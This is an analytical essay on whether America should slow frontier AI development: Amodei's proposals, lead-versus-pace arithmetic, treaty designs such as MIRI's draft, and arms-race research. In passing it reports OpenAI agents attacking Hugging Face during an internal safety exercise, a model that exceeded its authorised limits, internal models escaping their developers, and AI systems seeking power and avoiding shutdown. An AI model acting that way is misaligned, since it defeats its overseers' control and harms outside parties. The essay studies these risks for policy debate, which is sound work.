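Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It waits 14 days before letting most new frontier models work on their successors, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its shares rose about 9% on the day it announced this, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much. They may also have liked the prospect of rules that Anthropic already meets.

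Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every one of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for them, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who work beside far better-paid employees will be tempted to apply for jobs at the company, and Karpf cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's failure to restrain Enron. Part 2 partly meets this objection, since it would make access compulsory, but a law would also have to settle who pays the evaluators and how much.

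Mowshowitz supports the principles but worries that companies will comply only on paper. He says the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California and keeps a different one for its real decisions. If a company that campaigns for safety rules does this, regulators should expect at least as much paper compliance from companies that oppose the rules.

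### How much slowing a lead can pay for

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei wants democracies to slow AI development on their own only as far as their lead allows, because he fears that China could overtake them and dominate them militarily if they slowed further.

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that China needs six months to reach the level of today's best American models, and that new rules cut American progress to 80% of the Chinese pace. Each month, China makes one month's worth of progress and America makes 0.8 months' worth, so the American lead shrinks by 0.2 months. The two countries would be level after 30 months (6 ÷ 0.2). The table gives the result for other speeds and for a longer lead.

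| American pace, as a share of China's | Months until parity with a 6-month lead | Months until parity with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 120 |
| 80% | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 12 | 24 |
| 0% (complete stop) | 6 | 12 |

For a given lead, every row gives America the same amount of extra time, but a gentler slowdown spreads that time over a longer period. With a six-month lead, if America moves at 80% of China's pace, it takes 30 months to make 24 months' worth of progress, so it has gained six months for safety work by the time China draws level. If it stops completely, it gains the same six months at once.

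Amodei hopes to gain one or two years. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in Part 2 that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On these assumptions, a lead of that size would gain at most one year, the low end of what he hopes for.

Amodei would therefore widen the lead with tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation. The New Indian Express sees a tension between slowing down and pulling further ahead. The two aims are compatible in principle because the lead depends on the countries' relative speed. America could slow by a fifth without losing ground if chip controls slowed China by a fifth too. Timing is the harder problem, because Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over three to five years, according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, but he thinks a catastrophic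 swarm could arrive within one year.

The calculation also assumes that each country advances at a steady speed. If AI systems do more and more of the research, progress compounds, and a country that restrains this process while its rival does not could lose its lead much faster than the table shows. A 90-day waiting period would use up half of a six-month lead if all research stopped during it. People and older models could keep working, so the loss would be smaller, but the company would have to wait again after every new frontier model.

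### If China learns from American models

The table leaves out the possibility that China's progress depends on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another and meets less wind. The developers distill American models, buy training data cheaply a few months after American labs paid full price, and adopt methods that others have shown to work.

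ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without distillation. The second figure rests mainly on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. Evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, so the estimate could be well off.

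The earlier illustration changes a good deal if China relies on copying. Suppose China can match any American model after six months by copying it, but can only draw level through its own research, which is 13 months behind. If America again slows to 80% of its former pace, China's copying slows too, because there are fewer new models to copy, and at first China stays six months behind. Meanwhile, its own research closes the 13-month gap by 0.2 months every month, so China draws level after 65 months instead of 30. If it could only copy, it would never draw level.

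America then has about 13 months to spend on safety, rather than six. That is close to the lower end of what Amodei wants. Better defences against distillation would not add much to this. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the safeguards last, the visible lead should grow, but Chinese labs would no longer slow down as much when American labs did.

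ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing its lead and without first reaching an agreement with China. mtslive, in *America First*, suggested the same in August but called it speculation. The argument is weakest for a long slowdown, because once China caught up, it would have less to copy and more reason to do its own research.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. America would lose little of its lead, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But the rule would not slow the growth of AI capabilities, and it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a safety exercise inside OpenAI. Amodei's principles would cover that kind of danger because they also apply to internal models.

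### The claim that rules would put America second

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump against the September plan. The opponents of binding rules have a reasonable case. American law does not bind Chinese companies. A lead of a few months leaves little room for error, and a modest rule can grow into a burdensome one once an agency exists to enforce it. Officials with the power to stop a training run may also use it slowly, mistakenly or for political ends. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei does not say how to keep such officials in check.

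These objections carry weight against a law that lets an agency stop training, but almost none against a law like SB 53. Alexander's 1% estimate does not support Amodei's plan, because the estimate covers published safety policies and tests, not months of waiting. Likewise, even if a long waiting period would help China, that is no reason to reject safety tests.

Alexander also questions whether people who oppose safety rules because of China are consistent. He cites David Sacks, who opposed AI safety regulation as a White House adviser while trying to loosen chip export controls. By Alexander's figures, selling China advanced chips would narrow the US lead far more than any safety law then under discussion.

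### How the race became an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that talk of a race is a major obstacle to regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. Each government treats the other's progress as a reason to deregulate, and both end up exposed to dangerous systems. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help anyone win it.

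He thinks loosening AI regulation would help only if three things were true, and he rejects all three. The lead a country gained would have to last, regulation would have to slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed would have to do more for national security than the lost safeguards would have done.

On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he cites research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness and some gains in innovation. On the third, he argues that deregulation would make it easier for hostile states to spread disinformation and for small groups to build biological weapons, and would later encourage companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

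His evidence is uneven. A 2% gap on a set of tests does not show how many months behind China is. Rules on car exhausts are a poor guide to a law that could stop a company from training its main product. And if leads vanish as quickly as he says, America has little to gain by cutting safety rules, but it also has little lead to use for safety in the way Amodei proposes.

Abiri is more convincing when he says that people use the race to oppose regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China. The ban never became law. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen made the danger of a Chinese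 victory a central argument in an essay against safety regulation. Both men had money in the industry, and Abiri thinks such interests explain much of the race story's success.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

If Abiri is right, the rivalry should have weakened companies' own safety commitments in 2026 and kept governments from passing binding rules. If the opponents of rules are right, slowing down should have hurt the companies that did so.

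Anthropic's safety policy fits Abiri's account. In February the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the change is better evidence of pressure between companies than of pressure from China.

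OpenAI showed that a company can stop temporarily during a race. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models, as Parekh also notes. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

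No law required any of this, so opponents of regulation can cite it as proof that companies will act responsibly on their own. Supporters can reply that OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into another company. OpenAI may also have had motives besides safety, since customers have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions, and a company under investigation has reason to look careful. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have stopped sooner, or for longer, with fewer competitors.

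While other companies paused, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that holds back alone therefore risks losing ground to domestic rivals well before it loses any to Chinese ones. The pauses were too short and too recent to show whether they helped Chinese developers.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce it in court. This is what Abiri would predict from a president who constantly invokes the race with China. But Trump also likes deregulation and has close ties to the industry, and either could have led to the same agreement without the rivalry.

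Some states have passed binding AI rules. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed a law on frontier AI. The argument that the US is in an AI race with China therefore did not block all regulation, even though Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws. That argument may have kept the laws mild, but lobbying or legislators' doubts about how to regulate a new technology may also have done so.

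For the same reason, the state laws do not show whether strict rules would make America fall behind. American models stayed ahead after California acted, but its law adds perhaps 1% to the cost of training, which could hardly have ended their lead. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and no state has imposed anything like a 90-day waiting period.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Part 2 was received coolly outside Anthropic. Some critics want less regulation, but others want much more. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams) reports that Representative Greg Casar says slowing down is not enough, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. On the same day as Part 2, OpenAI published its own essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes,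 but Parekh points out that it gave governments no part in enforcing them.

The new Congress will be more willing to regulate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an exit poll at the November elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any federal law on frontier AI will need Trump's signature unless many Republicans vote with the Democrats.

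## The case for coordinated restraint

American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so supporters of coordinated restraint want limits that both governments accept. Many argue that mutual limits would serve each country's own security, and one version of that argument starts from the beliefs of people who want to race.

### Why a race to superintelligence may defeat its own purpose

In December 2024, a month after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence would make America less safe. They say that anyone who favours the race must believe both that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and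 Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and ask what follows.

A decisive advantage from AI would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals would match gradual military gains with projects of their own. It would also have to be large enough to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman think that a race under those conditions brings three dangers.

The first is war between great powers. If America were close to building such a system, Chinese leaders would expect to lose their ability to retaliate, and with it their independence. They would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories while they still could. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that America would not respond with nuclear ones.

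America could escape this danger if China did not realise what was at stake, but then China would not be racing and America would have no reason to race either. Keeping the project secret would be difficult, because a project of that size uses too much electricity to hide easily, and Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project. China might also hold back from attacking because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety. Tighter security protects America's lead from spies and so gives China more reason to attack.

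The second danger is loss of control, which would be both worse and more likely if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. Progress fast enough to leave every rival behind would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and a race would draw people and money away from that work. Katzke and Futerman claim only that people who expect superintelligence to be decisive should worry more about loss of control than people who don't, and take no position on how likely it is.

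The third danger, concentration of power, remains even if America wins and keeps the system under control. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over the rest of America as over foreign armies, so a coup would be much easier. Courts could hardly enforce a ruling against them, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper. Winning the race might therefore end American democracy, which Americans who want to race usually say they want to protect from Chinese authoritarianism.

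The argument works best against people like Aschenbrenner and Bessent, who describe a contest that one side wins outright. It is weaker against people who want an ordinary technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman accept America could pursue without racing to superintelligence. Its most doubtful assumption is that Chinese leaders would be alarmed enough to attack a nuclear-armed country.

### War without a decision to attack

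In an October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, Rendall and colleagues share much of this analysis, but their three dangers are losing the race, war and loss of control. They mention that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, but do not count it among the three. Including defeat is a useful correction, because advocates of racing often compare an American victory with a Chinese one, as if choosing to race guaranteed an American victory.

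They are also less sure that China would attack first. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless research. They do not rule out an attack, since America risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

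But war could also start without such a decision. A race would speed up the automation of weapons, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Each side might misjudge the other's strength and expect to win. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories. None of this requires Chinese leaders to believe in superintelligence, so the case for restraint does not depend on how they would react to it.

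On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues explain why an AI system might resist its operators without being hostile to them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system may seek resources and try to avoid shutdown. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such surveys record the opinions of people with no experience of superintelligence, but they show that the worry is common in the field.

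The two papers also differ on policy. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement not to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a ban could last, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in safety research, which countries can share or give away. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish methods for preventing that. During the Cold War, America shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

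Sharing research needs very little trust, and a government can start without waiting for the other side. But it does not slow anyone down. If controlling AI is as hard as Rendall and colleagues fear, researchers may need more time than a race allows, and limits would still be needed.

### Whether a rival would cheat

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Many people instead assume that a country would break any agreement as soon as it could do so undetected. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, a state that cheated would be secretly building the superintelligence it fears, and would set off the race it wanted to avoid if its rival found out. On this view, inspections do not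 have to be perfect, because both sides can tolerate more doubt about each other the more they fear a race.

Much still depends on what each side believes, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than a loss of control, they will build their own. They would hold back only if inspections lowered their estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10%.

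The reply therefore refutes the claim that cheating is always rational. It does not show that today's governments would keep an agreement, because a government that feels sure it can control superintelligence still has something to gain by cheating. In 2026, Trump and Bessent talked as if winning would be safe and only losing would be a disaster. Katzke and Futerman themselves consider political will a bigger obstacle than the technical problem of checking compliance.

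### Why evenly matched rivals should race less

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 strengthened the case for cooperating with China, though many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should run. If both runners start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should, because neither can be confident of surviving. So if China has caught up, the United States has more to lose by racing and more to gain from a truce.

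Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that a lead in AI may become more valuable as it grows, whereas the prize in a footrace is fixed. An AI system that is 5% better than the rival's might bring a 5% gain in wealth or military strength, while one that is 10% better might bring 20%. Economists say that such a contest has momentum, and the side that is ahead should press on. Goldstein and Salib answer that competitors who are level then have the least reason to invest, since the first steps ahead are worth the least and the rival can match them. This answer holds only if the rival does match them. If the rival might fail to keep up, each side has a reason to race, because a small lead could grow into a large one.

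The analogy has two further limits. Goldstein and Salib say that a runner should "run like mad" if nobody can cancel the race, so their argument supports negotiating but not slowing down alone. By their reasoning, a country that is far ahead should also keep running, and the American lead of several months to a year falls between a level start and a nine-and-a-half-mile advantage.

### A laboratory that both countries own

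Goldstein and Salib do not want to stop AI development, and their paper *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter". A country that gives up nuclear weapons can spend the money on houses or hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it could bring.

Goldstein and Salib's alternative relies on software costing almost nothing to copy. If the leading country always gave its best model to its rival, neither could dominate. A simple promise to share would not be credible, because either country could hide a better model. They therefore want the two governments to back one laboratory and make it the best in the world, so that each could be sure it had the best model available.

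The laboratory would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under two chief executives. The two governments would put their AI investments into the laboratory and share control and tax revenue equally. Its researchers would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The countries would also divide the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a country with one ten-thousandth as many chips could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model.

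The plan addresses the objection that restraint gives up the benefits of AI, but it would require large concessions from the United States. Dividing computing power equally would end the advantage that American chip controls protect. The plan would also give the Chinese Communist Party the tools for repression that Amodei most wants to deny it. The laboratory would also have to outpace every private company or persuade both governments to restrain those companies. Ending the race between the two states would relieve some of the pressure on safety work, but the laboratory would still be working towards more powerful systems.

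### What the four proposals would limit

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A single sentence is easy to agree on partly because it leaves out the hard questions, including when a frontier model becomes a superintelligence and who decides whether scientists have reached a consensus.

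A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that fills in such details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that America and China form a coalition and run its executive council, then bring in nearly every other country.

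The newest proposal is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some of the signatories were senior executives, and that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary.

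| Proposal | What it limits | Who must join | What would end the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | All development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence, and unmonitored groups of chips | America and China first, then nearly every country | Proven safety methods, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development |
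| Shared laboratory, April 2025 | Nothing directly; it divides the best models and computing power | Both governments and a leading developer from each country | No limit to lift |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to slow automated AI development | The US government, working with other countries | Left to any later agreement |

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter asks for the least, which helps to explain why they could both endorse it, and doing so committed them to nothing. But companies face a version of the states' problem, because none of them can slow down alone without losing ground, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models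 Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* concludes that companies and countries could slow down together only if they could check on one another. The tools for checking take time to build, and governments can start building them before they agree on whether to slow down.

### How the MIRI treaty would work

The draft treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

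To enforce the limit, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries could still use the models they already have.

The treaty also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary, because better algorithms have meant that reaching a given level of ability takes about two-thirds less computing each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A cap on computing alone, set in 2026, would therefore permit developers to train models by 2031 with much of the ability it was meant to rule out. Rendall and colleagues doubt that bans can last for the same reason. A research ban addresses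 the problem in principle, but inspectors would find research much harder to detect than a data centre.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, China would catch up in about six months. If both paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years, so they want nearly every country to join eventually. The world survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues do not expect it to survive one uncontrolled superintelligence, so they consider a single failure intolerable.

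Katzke and Futerman accept imperfect inspections, which may be enough to stop two frightened governments from racing. A treaty with this aim needs stricter ones, because imperfect inspections may miss a single reckless group that ignores the danger. The more certain someone is that superintelligence would be fatal, the stricter the treaty they need, and the harder it will be to get other countries to accept it.

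### Who would bear the costs

Goldstein and Salib's complaint that restraint gives up huge benefits applies more to some proposals than to others. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave companies free to build better medical software or translation tools. The MIRI treaty would give up far more. It exempts specialised uses such as self-driving cars, but it would stop general models from improving, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues admit this and answer that no benefit justifies even a 10% risk of human extinction. That answer is persuasive to anyone who accepts the 10%, but someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 could easily see decades without better medicines as the greater harm.

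Others object that a limit favours whoever is ahead when it begins. The MIRI treaty could disappoint both sides. Countries would keep their existing models, so China would start with weaker ones and could not train large new ones to catch up. America could not use its chips to widen its lead, and would share the executive council equally with China. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead", though it might be more accurate to say that it preserves the present gap but removes most of its future value.

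This objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, because nobody has built one and so there is no lead to freeze. Under broader limits, the side that gives up more would probably want something in return, such as access to computing power. Goldstein and Salib's equal split is one such bargain, but a negotiator would not have to offer that much.

The treaty might also help governments become more authoritarian, since it would let them watch researchers and gather AI chips in a few monitored places. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If it is far off, the surveillance would still begin now, for a benefit that might never come.

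### Whether enforcement could start a war

A treaty that countries can break without penalty may not restrain them, but punishing a nuclear power could start the war the treaty is meant to prevent. Under the MIRI draft, countries would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike.

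Katzke and Futerman think such threats would rarely be necessary. Leaders who understand how dangerous a race would be already have a reason to comply, and the prospect of a rival resuming its own programme may be enough of a penalty.

Their reply is convincing for America and China, since neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Force would also add little to a treaty between the two, which would last only as long as each preferred it to a race. The coalition could cut off chip supplies to a smaller country that refused to join, because very few companies can make chips. The risk of war is therefore a serious objection to a treaty that relies on attacking a great power, but a weak one to an agreement that either side can leave if the other cheats.

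Even that kind of agreement could end badly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might suspect a secret project and have to choose between tolerating it and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. But a race also carries a risk of war, so critics of enforcement need to show that a treaty would make war more likely than a race would.

### Agreements between rivals who distrust each other

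Many people who expect the rivalry to last think it rules out coordinated restraint. They argue that restraint requires trust, and that two countries that restrict each other's companies and prepare for war over Taiwan will not trust each other.

Supporters of restraint reply that distrust is the reason to sign an agreement with inspections. America has never needed a treaty to count the nuclear warheads of Britain, its ally, but it signed New START with Russia, which limited both countries' nuclear forces and let each check on the other. Scher and colleagues assume that America and China will suspect each other of hiding chips, so their draft agreement supports each country's efforts to verify compliance for itself. AI Frontiers suggests that the two governments begin with a dialogue between officials and technical experts. The governments agreed to hold talks on AI in 2026 while they were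 still imposing sanctions on each other's companies.

The reply shows that rivals do not need to trust each other before they can agree, but it does not show that they will agree or that an agreement will survive when relations get worse. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because checks thorough enough to prove compliance often expose too much about a country's defences.

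Katzke and Futerman expected a project to build superintelligence to be separate enough from ordinary commercial AI that inspectors could monitor it without learning much else. This was more plausible in 2024. By 2026, AI companies were using the same models to serve customers and to help build more capable successors, so inspectors looking for work on superintelligence would have to examine the companies' main business.

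## What security research says about arms races and AI

People who want to race China on AI and people who want a truce both tend to call the competition an arms race. Political scientists have spent decades studying arms races and whether they lead to war. Their findings apply to AI only if the AI competition works like the arms races they studied.

### Whether the label fits

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at an American think tank, argued that military competition in AI does not meet the definition of an arms race. He took his definition from Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). In an arms race, two or more countries of roughly equal strength increase their military spending abnormally fast, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military budgets have historically grown by 4% or 5% a year after inflation.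 In an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 25%.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China are comparable rivals whose defence policies depend on each other. But the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget, so doubling that sum in a year would have raised the whole budget by just 0.7%. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1%. These figures cover only the United States, while the test for an arms race requires evidence from both countries, and he admits that military spending on AI is hard to count.

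Companies spend far more on AI than armies do. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that these companies seek profit and that the leading ones do not build weapons, which also counts against calling the competition an arms race. But commercial and military AI are hard to separate, since China's army buys commercial models too.

Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies that changed whole economies. Even if Scharre is right that "arms race" is the wrong label for competition over AI, people still have reason to fear falling behind China, because a country can lose badly in a contest over such technologies. In 1790 China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe's share was 62% and China's was 6%, and European states had used their industrial wealth to conquer much of the world.

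Particular military uses of AI could still set off an arms race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that most scholars distinguish AI as a whole from its military applications in this way. Scharre worries most about speed. An army that waits for human approval before it fires may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to let machines decide more. Neither gains a lasting advantage, and both end up with less control over a war. Automated trading has caused similar trouble on stock exchanges, where prices have collapsed within minutes. Regulators added "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but two states at war have no regulator above them.

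Scharre also fears that armies will skip tests in order to deploy AI first. The Pentagon cut testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, under pressure to keep to a schedule. It ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre advises governments not to talk about an AI arms race, because doing so may encourage shortcuts. But according to Lawfare, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI, he said that military AI would be a race and that moving too slowly was riskier than using systems with "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow human intentions.

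### When arming makes both sides less safe

An old saying advises anyone who wants peace to prepare for war, on the theory that nobody attacks a strong country. In a security dilemma, the same preparations frighten a rival into arming too. In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two factors determine which result to expect.

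The danger of an arms race depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, the weapons a state buys to feel safe endanger its neighbours more than they protect it, and whoever strikes first in a crisis has a large advantage. If defending is easier, both sides can be safe at once and neither gains by hurrying.

The other factor is whether governments can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. A fortress can't be used to invade, so a peaceful state can build one without alarming its neighbours. But a state that builds an invasion fleet reveals that it is preparing to attack.

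| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot tell attack from defence | The most dangerous case: arming for safety looks like aggression, and striking first pays | Arming causes alarm, but both sides can still be safe |
| Governments can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors can still win | The safest case: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

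Governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than which one actually does. In 1914 many European generals thought a quick attack would win the war, so their armies hurried to mobilise. In the trench warfare that followed, defence had the advantage.

AI belongs in the top row, because people can use a system like Claude Mythos for either purpose. To change that, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. A government that wanted to hide its military AI could leave the watermark out, so the cartel would have to deter this. Their proposal appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection of papers commissioned by the RAND Corporation,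 an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

Whether AI makes attack or defence easier is less clear. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon guesses that it will help defenders in a land war, because attackers have to cross open ground and AI makes the fire against them more accurate. If both sides had AI that could hack military networks, neither could trust its own systems, which might make both more cautious. But if only one side could secure its networks and disable the enemy's, it would have a good reason to attack before the enemy caught up.

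Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military competition in AI by showing what works in battle. They think the effect on the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

Jervis's theory is most useful for rivals who mainly want to be safe. Scharre cites another political scientist, Charles Glaser, who points out that making a rival less secure can be good if it deters aggression. Chhabra would say that this applies to China. Even then, American weapons could provoke a response that left America no safer.

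### What followed past arms races

Wallace's 1979 article, the source of Scharre's definition, is the best-known attempt to count how often arms races end in war. Wallace looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Diehl (1983) repeated the count for 1816 to 1970 in *Arms Races and Escalation* and got a very different result. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no such build-up before them. Diehl concluded that there was no apparent relationship between mutual build-ups and escalation to war.

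The two studies differ mainly in what they counted. Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two countries' military spending to get a single score. Growth of 40% in one country and 2% in its rival would score 80, almost the same as growth of 9% in both, so a build-up by one country could count as an arms race. Wallace also counted each pair of opposing countries in the world wars separately. The First World War began with two great powers fighting three others, so it could count as six wars. Diehl changed both the score and the way he counted disputes.

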